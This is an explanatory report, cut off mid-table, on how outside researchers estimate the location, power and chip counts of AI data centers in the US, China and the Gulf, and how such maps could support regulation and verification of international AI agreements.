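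xAI's cluster in Atlanta occupies part of a building owned by the data center company QTS. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* lists 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s there, with 17 MW of IT power, and tentatively dates their start to February 2025. Images from August 2025 and July 2026 show no significant change to the building. Epoch AI can't use the cooling equipment to estimate xAI's share because other tenants depend on it too.

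A tax break approved by a Fulton County development agency in January 2024 revealed the cluster. It covered $700 million of AI equipment for X, Elon Musk's social network. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment—and getting a tax break*, obtained the final agreement through a records request. The agreement showed that xAI had joined the deal but didn't make clear how the two companies would divide the equipment. X had rented space on the campus for more than a decade, so a search for new leases would have missed the cluster.

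The chip counts came from other documents submitted to the agency. Without them, the dollar figure would have given only a rough estimate. Epoch AI assumes that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $26 million per megawatt:

$700 million / $26 million per MW ≈ 27 MW

That is almost 60% more than the 17 MW based on the chips.

Colocation is easier to map when one company rents a whole building. At Prometheus, Epoch AI expects each of the three halls that Meta is renting from the developer Vantage to add 64 MW. Lease data can also help narrow the search. According to SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence*, Meta leased more capacity in advance in the second half of 2024 than any other big cloud company, mostly in Ohio, which points to a state but doesn't identify the buildings.

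Cloud deals can reveal a tenant and sometimes its approximate share of a site's chips. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, an AI startup, agreed to pay $150 million a month for chips and other hardware at Colossus 2. Google's deal with SpaceX, described earlier, works out to about $8,400 per chip per month. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, or about $5,700 for each of the site's mostly older chips. At those prices, Reflection would get between 18,000 and 26,000 chips, or 4 to 6% of the 440,000 in SpaceX's filing.

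Such deals are easy to miss and can change quickly. Epoch AI's August entry for Colossus 2 doesn't list Reflection as a user, although Axios had reported the deal in June. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Denser chips won't help outsiders identify tenants, and more tenants will probably go unidentified as more AI companies rent from one another.

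### Old factories and warehouses

Searches of satellite images often start with cleared land, and a conversion skips that stage. Colossus 1, for example, is in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first construction, a new road, to April 24, 2024, and estimates that the site had 100,000 H100e running by September 2. That took 131 days, whereas the first building at Stargate Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to operation. A researcher who checked images of the factory every six months could have missed the whole conversion.

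The site became known anyway, partly because a factory doesn't have enough power or cooling for 100,000 AI chips, so xAI had to add both, mostly outdoors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, marked two substations on a Google Earth image in July 2024, about eight weeks before Epoch AI's date for the first 100,000 H100e. One was an existing 8 MW substation, and the other was a planned 150 MW one. A third, about the same size as the planned one, appeared later. The Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matches the extra power xAI had requested from the utility.

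The turbine permit, aerial photographs of unpermitted turbines and Musk's posts about the chips provided other evidence. In May 2026, the power figure and chip count from Anthropic's rental deal roughly confirmed Epoch AI's estimates. A company that sought less publicity and had enough grid power from the start would have left fewer clues, but its substations and cooling units would still have been visible.

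Colossus 1 also kept changing after it opened. In September 2025, while xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW, then restored the higher figure in November. An analyst with only the September image could have underestimated the site's power by about a fifth.

xAI has converted a warehouse too. Cleanview lists a building of about 810,000 square feet in Southaven, Mississippi, that used to belong to the logistics company GXO. The large flat roof would have been no help in spotting the change, since it was there before. The turbines that xAI installed nearby are a better clue. Crypto mines turned to AI, discussed earlier, are similar, except that they already have a large power connection.

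### Existing cloud halls

AI servers in an existing cloud data center are much harder to notice than those in a converted factory. The data center already has cooling, generators and a substation, and if its total power stays the same, the owner may not need to add any equipment outside. A researcher could then estimate the building's power correctly and still miss all the AI computing.

Meta (2025) did this on a large scale. It emptied five working data centers and built a single cluster of 129,000 H100s in them within months. By the chip formula used earlier, the cluster needs:

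129,000 × 700 W × 1.74 ≈ 157 MW

That is about 31 MW per building, which is consistent with Meta's statement that a building typically has power in the low tens of megawatts. Meta's disclosure gave the owner, the chip type and the number of chips, but not the location. Epoch AI at first mistakenly placed the cluster at Prometheus.

Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany is partly a conversion. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a conventional data center that was running web traffic two years earlier. It now has hundreds of thousands of AI chips in several linked buildings, and Meta used the first phase to train its Muse models. A 2024 map of AI data centers could have correctly left out the existing buildings. Epoch AI focuses on data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it is more likely to miss older halls that owners have since converted.

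Newer chips make such conversions harder but not impossible. Meta's older halls have no building-wide liquid cooling, so Meta placed two racks holding 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips between four racks of cooling equipment that transfers the heat to the air. The chips use about 140 kW, which averages 23 kW per rack across all six, only a little more than twice the power of an ordinary rack.

At the same ratio, one of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks, at 190 to 230 kW, would need five to seven cooling racks. These take up a lot of floor space, but a hall that runs short of power before space may have room for them. This gap will probably shrink as companies put their newest chips in purpose-built halls, though older halls could stay in use for AI for years.

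Chip sales and ownership estimates give a limited indication of how much capacity the maps miss. If a company seems to own far more chips than its mapped sites can hold, the rest must be elsewhere, but they could be in converted halls, rented space, unfinished buildings or warehouses.

### Amazon's buildings without visible fans

Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data center. The building has no obvious fans outside, so overhead images don't show equipment that researchers can easily count and measure.

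Company statements show how many chips such a building can hold. In October 2025, Amazon reported 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana. If they were all in New Carlisle's first seven buildings, each building held about 71,000 on average. If more buildings had started operating by then, the average was lower, but probably still in the tens of thousands.

Because Amazon repeats its designs, a reliable power figure for one building can be used to estimate the power of others. Backup generators are also visible from above, as the Federation of American Scientists shows in an outlined image of Amazon's Madison Mega Site, and an air permit can supply their ratings. Grid contracts can help check the total. Together, these sources can make the power estimate nearly as accurate as at other sites, but they don't show whether a particular building has Trainium chips or ordinary cloud servers.

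If denser chips force Amazon to add large outdoor cooling units, this gap will shrink, at least for new buildings.

### Small sites

Epoch AI acknowledges that data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. They attract less news coverage, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that they may be in existing buildings or city centers, without the features that identify a large campus. They also take more work to map per megawatt. Matching the 340 MW of Colossus 1 would take 20 sites the size of xAI's Atlanta cluster, and a researcher would need documents for each one.

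A short calculation shows how many small sites could account for the missing computing. The earlier estimates were about 17 million H100e at mapped sites and 37 million in the world, which leaves 20 million. Suppose a typical small site has 50 MW of IT power and 1,000 H100e per megawatt:

50 × 1,000 = 50,000 H100e per site

20,000,000 / 50,000 = 400 sites

Four hundred small sites is plausible, since SemiAnalysis alone tracks more than 6,000 facilities. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's coverage, the number could be anywhere from about 90 to 800. It could be lower because some of the missing computing must be at larger sites that no one has mapped. It could also be higher if most small sites are closer in size to xAI's 17 MW cluster.

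Chip sales are the best evidence of how much capacity is missing, but they don't show where it is. Local power contracts and tax agreements can locate individual sites. Rules that cover smaller users would help more. For example, the Texas audit's planned report on sites as small as 25 MW would help if the public version includes names.

Denser chips make a small AI hall easier to recognize because they need more cooling for their floor area, but they also allow each small site to hold more computing. Based on the earlier figures, 50 MW of H100s provides about 41,000 H100e, while 50 MW of Google's TPU v7 provides about 70,000. The share of AI computing at small sites could still fall if giant campuses grow faster.

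### Training one model across several campuses

Epoch AI's database groups buildings by distance rather than by network. A company can use several campuses to train one model, so the largest training run could exceed the capacity of the largest entry.

The simplest way to train one model across several sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. Each site then calculates a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters should change, and the sites combine their gradients before the next step. If the exchange is slow, expensive chips sit idle.

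Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes several sites supporting a single training job, with 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber in the wider network. The company chose distant sites because land and power are limited in any one place. Light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a signal takes about 6 milliseconds to get from one campus to the other if the route is fairly direct.

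Epoch AI estimates 769,000 H100e at Atlanta and 446,000 in Wisconsin. Together that is about 1.2 million, 58% more than Atlanta alone and slightly more than Colossus 2 had in August, before its latest expansion. Epoch AI labels its Atlanta entry as part of the "Microsoft AI WAN" project, which helps readers add up the linked sites. That total is the most the two sites could put into one job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the network also lets the company assign different kinds of AI work to different sites, and outsiders can't see how it divides the work on a given day.

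Companies have already trained models across sites. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* cites Google's statement that it trained Gemini across multiple sites and OpenAI's confirmation that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Even one site often needs links between buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a network for such a cluster and says that more than 100,000 chips will inevitably span several buildings. Its method keeps each copy of the model within one building, so that only the less urgent data exchanges travel between buildings.

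In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025), the researchers tested the idea on paper with a 10 GW run across 23 sites and 4,800 km of fiber. They assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and a link of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second between neighboring sites. If each parameter's gradient takes 16 bits, sending them all takes:

72 × 10¹² × 16 / (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19 seconds

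The distance adds about 0.02 seconds. Each training step would take around 5 seconds, so the exchange would slow training by less than 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the construction budget. Each site would have 300 to 800 MW, so a map could show all 23 sites without showing that they formed one cluster.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses as long as they can find enough power, because splitting a training run across distant sites requires more permits and engineering work and gives the run more ways to fail.

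### Evidence from 2026

Google DeepMind has shown that training across distant sites can work with much slower links. In its method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, before sharing the result. The system averages the differences between the old parameters and each site's new ones, then uses that average to update the shared model. Sharing every H steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of H.

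*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a newer version in which a central program updates the shared model once enough sites have sent their updates, so one slow site doesn't hold up the rest. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. The experiments used on the order of a thousand real chips, and the results for millions of chips came from simulated failures, so they don't show that a frontier-scale run would go as smoothly.

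Combining sites worked less well for SpaceX, which planned to train Grok on three campuses together. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company had trouble with delays between Colossus 1 and the other two campuses, which were more than 10 miles away. An aging network and a mix of chip generations made this worse, since faster chips had to wait for slower ones. Adding up the three campuses' capacity would have overstated what SpaceX could use for one training run. Google's newer method addresses both problems. In its tests, chips of different generations matched the results of a single type, but at a far smaller scale.

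Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from the results, is easier to split between sites. One site can generate the attempts while another updates the model, so the main traffic between them is the updated model parameters. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this with 16 chips in one data center and 8 in another, using a model with 9 billion parameters. Better transfer software cut each training step from 68 to 60 seconds. The test was tiny, but the paper describes using spare inference capacity at a second data center as a realistic production setup. Sites that appear only to serve users could therefore contribute to training.

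Smaller companies can now buy linked capacity too. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) describes a commercial service that joins two QTS data centers 83 km apart into one cluster. A tracker would have to identify the tenant in both shared buildings and learn that the sites are linked. Meta also plans to spread AI work across regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

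Training over the internet with many small contributors is a more distant concern. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year, but its developers are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

Company statements are the best evidence of which campuses work together, because satellite images and power contracts don't show what a fiber link is used for. Without such a statement, the safest upper limit on a company's largest training run is all the AI computing it owns or rents. Chip ownership estimates and cloud deals can give a rough figure for that total, but it will usually be far above the size of the actual run, because much of the computing is used to serve users. Telling which campuses work together is becoming a bigger problem as power shortages push companies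 to more places and the software for linking them improves.

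## Mapping sites in China and the Gulf

Outsiders can rarely find records for sites in China or the Gulf as detailed as the American air permits, tax agreements and utility cases used heavily in earlier sections. They rely more on satellite images, along with company statements, official announcements and the few documents that local authorities publish. These sources can show that a site exists and roughly when construction finished, but they seldom give its power capacity.

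### What replaces permits and grid filings

Chinese local governments publish some of their approvals for investment projects, and builders publish tenders inviting bids to supply equipment or do construction work. Bloomberg used both, along with company filings, in a July 2025 investigation of data centers planned in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. The documents described 39 projects for which builders sought a total of more than 115,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, which US export rules bar from China. If the chips were all H100s, they would have about 40% more computing capacity than Huawei's Horinger campus, described below. But approvals and tenders show only what builders hope to buy. Bloomberg did not establish that the projects had obtained the chips, so a map should show these sites as proposals.

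State media sometimes give regional totals. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua, puts Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, after nearly quadrupling in less than two years. One petaflops is 10¹⁵ operations per second, but a chip's speed depends on the number format, and an H100 is about half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit:

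363,000 / 0.99 ≈ 367,000 H100e if the total is for 16-bit arithmetic

363,000 / 1.979 ≈ 183,000 H100e if it is for 8-bit arithmetic

The first is more likely, since a national total from the same period uses 16-bit figures. Either way, the total may include ordinary servers and doesn't help estimate the size of any one site.

Researchers can use company announcements to decide where to look. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision Group has finished what it calls the world's largest "single-unit" AI computing facility in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. It isn't clear what counts as a single unit, so researchers would still need to estimate the facility's capacity.

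Sites also look different from above. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates may be inside buildings, where researchers can't count the transformers, so a site without a visible substation may still have electricity. At Horinger, the backup generators are also harder to count because they are in an enclosure beside the main building. That leaves the cooling equipment as the main evidence of capacity.

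### Huawei's Horinger campus

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the best-studied Chinese sites. Cottier, Bye and their colleagues at Epoch AI estimated its capacity from commercial satellite images and public sources (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Huawei designs AI chips and owns those at the site.

The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings. The West and South buildings have many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. In the North zone, one roof has three towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Since AI servers need far more cooling than ordinary ones, the researchers left the North zone out of the total. It could contain a few AI servers, but probably not enough to change the result much.

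They then dated the start of each remaining building, mostly from signs that its fans were moving. Satellites often record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade leaves colored "ghosts" in the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives this timeline:

| Building | Counted as running from | Total IT power (MW) | Total H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 11, 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | Moving fans |
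| 4 (South) | May 12, 2026 | 87 | 41,000 | Moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 (South) | August 18, 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | Moving fans |
| 2 (West) | December 22, 2026 (projected) | 216 | 104,000 | Local completion notice |
| 6 (South) | February 17, 2028 (projected) | 351 | 141,000 | Pace of similar buildings |

The first three dates are when the images were taken, so each building may have started weeks or months earlier. Building 4 also shows why it is worth waiting for signs of use. Its structure was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but the building took almost 15 more months to reach what Epoch AI considers full operation. In an image from March 2026, vapor was rising from Building 1 but not from Building 4, which still had a crane over it.

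Epoch AI used a local government notice to date Building 2, much as it might use a Texas construction filing for a site in the United States. According to the notice, the building completed its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished and allowed three more months to install the servers. The notice is good evidence that Building 2 was not yet running in September, but the three months are an assumption.

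### From Horinger's cooling towers to its chips

Epoch AI's cooling model gives a total of 286 MW of IT power for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5. Epoch AI then multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the wider district around the campus:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

This is almost exactly the 216 MW in the table, so the discount seems to apply to the power figures as well as the chip counts. The three running buildings would then have about 224 MW of capacity, of which 170 MW is in use. The 170 MW is therefore not quite the same measure as IT power elsewhere in this reference, because it leaves out the capacity for empty racks.

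The researchers estimated the chips from what Huawei was selling four months before each building started. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Disclosures from Huawei suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the 81,000 H100e. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

The occupancy rate is the weakest part of the estimate. It covers the whole New Area, and a building that has just opened may be much emptier than the average. The site would have about 107,000 H100e if every rack in the three buildings were full, and about 53,000 if half were. Moving fans don't show how full a building is, because they also run when it is partly filled.

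The chip type is also uncertain. If the Horinger estimate were cut by 45%, as the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus was, it would fall to about 44,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye compare their count with Huawei's total sales and find that Horinger would have used 11% of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but 5% or 15% would be plausible too.

Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would be far behind Colossus 2, the largest American site. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and the share is about 5.5% after Colossus 2's latest expansion. Horinger has 14% of Colossus 2's IT power. It has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2, so weaker chips account for much of the gap in computing capacity.

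Building 6 would widen that difference. It can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, and Epoch AI assumes it will be filled to 76% of that capacity with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT. By the figures in the table, the building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt. H100e measures only peak 8-bit arithmetic, so it may undervalue a chip that mainly improves other features, such as memory.

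### Alibaba's Zhangbei site and DeepSeek's planned campus

Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, has almost the same estimated IT power as Horinger, 169 MW. But Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives it only 32,000 H100e, because it assumes that the site uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia made weak enough to comply with earlier export rules. The entry cites no company statement about the chips at the site. With other chips, the same power would support very different amounts of computing:

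| Chips assumed | H100e per MW | H100e in 169 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, Epoch AI's assumption | 190 | 32,000 |
| Mostly Ascend 910C, as at Horinger | 480 | 81,000 |
| Nvidia B200, as at the Fairwater campuses | 1,210 | 204,000 |

The last row is unlikely, since Alibaba would have had to get around export controls to obtain so many B200s. Epoch AI has argued that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. This makes H20s a reasonable guess, but it doesn't rule out a mix of chips.

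The power estimate is also uncertain because Epoch AI has only two sharp images of Zhangbei. In September 2025, a large substation was connected to transmission lines, and Buildings 1 to 3 had all their new chillers. In late December, Buildings 4 to 6 had theirs too, but there was snow in some of the fans on Buildings 4 and 5. Warm exhaust would have melted it, so those chillers were off. Epoch AI still counts all six buildings as running from January 3, 2026, less than two weeks later.

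Snow on chillers suggests that they were idle, but it doesn't prove that the servers were, because a few chillers may be enough to cool a busy building in an Inner Mongolian or Hebei winter. Still, half of Zhangbei's 169 MW depends on a start that no later image has confirmed.

DeepSeek's planned campus in Inner Mongolia has a reported chip count but no known location to photograph. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there, mainly to answer users' requests. The sources are unnamed people familiar with the plan, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. At the power and performance Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's Building 6, those chips would need about 280 MW and provide 78,000 H100e. This fits the report that they would fill only part of a gigawatt-scale site.

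Knowing that the site is in Inner Mongolia isn't enough to find it. The region covers about 1.2 million square kilometers, more than 600 times the area of Madison County, where Epoch AI found Amazon's site. Tenders or a local investment approval could narrow the search to a county.

### Why maps show so few Chinese sites

Epoch AI's database started with American sites and added sites abroad later, so the number of Chinese entries partly reflects the order in which researchers worked. Chinese sites also take more effort because fewer documents are available to confirm what an image seems to show. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs broadly but reviewed only several top contenders in depth. They concluded that only two of these, VNET Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

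Many Chinese sites are probably too small to stand out. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the private intelligence company Strider, cites a government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Companies that have obtained banned chips also have reason not to advertise where the chips are.

A rough calculation shows how misleading a count of mapped sites would be. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has about 15% of the world's AI computing. Applied to the world total of 37 million H100e estimated earlier, this gives:

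37,000,000 × 0.15 ≈ 5.6 million H100e

That is nearly 70 times Horinger's capacity. The 15% is at least a year old and the world total is uncertain, but even a third of that figure would leave a great deal of computing outside the few mapped sites.

Official totals are hard to compare with this. Tao reports that China had 788 exaflops (788,000 petaflops) of AI computing in 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e. Strider puts China's target for the whole of 2025 at only 105 exaflops. China is unlikely to have exceeded that target more than sevenfold by June, so the two figures probably use different number formats or definitions.

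Chip sales are a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100e each, those chips alone provide about 690,000 H100e, more than eight times Horinger's total.

Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, which a map of China would miss. An important case is Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where the developer DayOne has large campuses. DayOne began as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS, and its tenants reportedly include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. GDS trades on an American stock exchange, so its filings described the Johor campuses until DayOne separated from it. This makes Johor easier to document than Inner Mongolia, though such filings show how much space an operator has leased but are less informative about which chips a tenant has installed. Frequent cloud over Johor also makes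 clear satellite images harder to get.

### Stargate UAE: announced size and visible progress

Companies in the Gulf publicize their plans, but outsiders have had trouble checking them. Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. According to Merit Street Media, it is the first phase of a campus that would cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) and eventually have 5 GW of capacity. The Emirati company G42 is building it through its subsidiary Khazna, whose Ajman site is discussed above.

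The partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports that G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years. In December 2025, the head of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, said the first phase would be complete in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* has only one sharp image of the site, from November 16, 2025. It shows two partly built halls and no clear sign of others. In late November 2026, the entry listed no running capacity and projected that the first 200 MW would start on December 1. That date comes from comparing the November 2025 image with the Ajman site, which was due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi halls looked three to six months behind Ajman but were going up faster. Now that December 1 has passed, anyone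 who reads the timeline without its notes could easily mistake the projected 200 MW for running capacity, although the latest image is more than a year old.

Epoch AI's median projection for the full gigawatt, January 2028, also looks optimistic, because three years from G42's statement would be October 2028. The plan has also changed since then. War broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel on February 28, 2026, and Iran attacked targets in the Gulf states. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report citing six people familiar with the matter, says the UAE is revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, says the new plan is a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single campus.

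If the UAE goes ahead with this, the original 10-square-mile outline will be a poor guide to where the capacity ends up. Smaller sites are harder to find, and builders trying to protect equipment from attack may also put more of it out of sight.

### Power and chips for Stargate UAE

Little public information is available about the site's power supply. AIGazine, summarizing work by SemiAnalysis, reports that the site will have four 340 MW gas turbines, which should deliver around 1 GW in the desert heat instead of their combined rating of about 1.36 GW. Epoch AI counts the announced gigawatt as IT power, but at a peak PUE of 1.4, 1 GW of supply would support only about 710 MW of IT power. If these second-hand turbine figures are right, either the site will need another source of electricity, or the announced gigawatt is facility power and Epoch AI's projection is too high.

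Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the whole campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. A load that large would be hard to leave out of national power planning.

The number of chips depends on American export policy. The partners said they would use Nvidia's GB300 systems, and the analyst firm TrendForce estimates that each server with 72 chips draws about 140 kW:

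200,000 kW / 140 kW × 72 ≈ 103,000 chips

Epoch AI cites reported export terms that would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The first 200 MW would use about one year's allowance. Epoch AI projects another 1.77 million H100e by January 2028, 13 months later. Even if G42 could use two more years' allowance by then, each chip would have to match about 9 H100s, roughly three and a half times the computing power of a GB300. Newer chips may make that possible, but a delay in deliveries or export licenses would leave finished halls partly empty.

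Saudi Arabia's plans depend on the same licenses. In November 2025, xAI and the state-backed company Humain announced a 500 MW data center in the kingdom. That month the US Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. By TrendForce's figure, 35,000 chips would need about 68 MW, or 14% of the announced site. If the license counts "superchips", the share would be roughly double. Later licenses could raise the limit, so the current limit is a better guide to the site's first phase than to its final size.

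### Limits on images of the Gulf in 2026

The war also made it harder to buy detailed images of the region. The two main American suppliers, Planet Labs and Vantor, both restricted access:

- **Early March:** Planet delayed new images of the Gulf states and nearby areas by four days. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Vantor also limited access to parts of the region, citing its own policies.
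- **March 10:** Planet extended the delay to two weeks, according to Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. It said at the time that this was its own decision.
- **April:** Planet began withholding images indefinitely, including those taken since March 9. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so.
- **July:** Planet started to restore access, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

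Access was only partly restored. According to a November New York Times opinion piece summarized in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), it remained restricted for much of the year. But at least some Gulf images were available by the autumn. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) includes a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on September 18.

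The restrictions may explain why Epoch AI has no newer sharp image of Stargate UAE, but they can't be the only reason, because the war started more than three months after the November 2025 image. Images are expensive, and Epoch AI may have given priority to other sites.

Researchers still had alternatives. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped covering. Sentinel-2 images also remained available, and the Washington Post used them to check 109 satellite images published by Iranian media of damaged American bases, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026).

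Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show whether the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is ready, but they would show whether construction has spread beyond the first two buildings since November 2025.

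## Use in regulation and in verifying international agreements

Governments and the public can use maps of AI data centers to check companies' claims, support domestic rules, and verify an international agreement on AI. Verifying an agreement requires by far the strongest evidence. One image can disprove a company's claim about one site, but a government that limits its own AI development will want to know that the map includes all of its rival's sites.

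### Checking companies and permits

A rough estimate is often enough to check a claim, as it was when Epoch AI disputed that Colossus 2 had already reached a gigawatt.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that state governments and civil society groups compare images with permits. At Colossus 1, aerial photographs exposed the unpermitted turbines in spring 2025, and a satellite image from October 19 showed 12 turbines, within the 15 that the new permit allowed. The Federation took the satellite image as a sign that xAI was complying. That was fair for Colossus 1, but by December the company had 27 unpermitted turbines in Southaven, so judging a company's compliance requires checking all its sites.

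Grid planners could use the same images to see which projects waiting for a grid connection have cleared land or laid foundations, instead of relying on developers' assurances.

### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union already requires operators to report data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, according to the law firm CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*. Operators send each site's name, location, owner and type to a European database, along with figures on its energy and water performance. Satellite searches become reliable at roughly 10 MW, twenty times the reporting threshold, so the database should include many sites that outside researchers would miss.

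The public sees little of the data in the EU database. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) explains that authorities must keep data on individual sites confidential, and that the European Commission may publish only national and EU totals. But the underlying directive requires member states to make operators publish their owner, municipality and performance figures. The trade association EUDCA points out this conflict and says that what becomes public depends on how each country writes the directive into its own law. A draft regulation from the European Commission (2026) would use the database to issue electronic labels rating each data center's energy performance, which may give the public a little more information.

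The United States had no single federal reporting regime as of late October 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint*. Members of Congress have proposed at least two:

- The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced on October 29, would have the Energy Information Administration collect and publish data on existing and proposed sites. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that operators would have to disclose ownership, energy and water use, and any nondisclosure agreements with officials. Fines could reach $1 million a day.
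- A bill by Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint to the EPA every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce both bills again.

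Vindman's bill would do more for mapping, because it would make figures for individual sites public. Researchers could then check their estimates for many more data centers than the few whose owners have disclosed anything precise. But the disclosures Edwards lists cover ownership, resources and costs, so outsiders would still have to infer what chips each site has.

Mapping could help enforce such laws by revealing large sites that had failed to report. It would be less useful for sites close to the threshold. If Epoch AI estimated a site's IT power at 45 MW, the 80% range would be about 32 to 63 MW. That estimate would justify questioning the operator but not imposing a fine. The law would also have to specify whether the threshold applies to IT power or facility power, because at a peak PUE of 1.4, a site reaches 50 MW of facility power with only 36 MW of IT power.

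### What a treaty would have to verify

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to AI development. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues drafted a possible treaty that would limit the number of calculations in a training run. Governments would verify compliance mainly by tracking AI chips.

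Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in this draft and in proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The last column below shows how long an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100e would take to exceed each one, if it ran at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed:

| Proposal | Training limit (operations) | Smallest cluster to monitor or license | Time to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
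| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 1.5 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given | 15 days |
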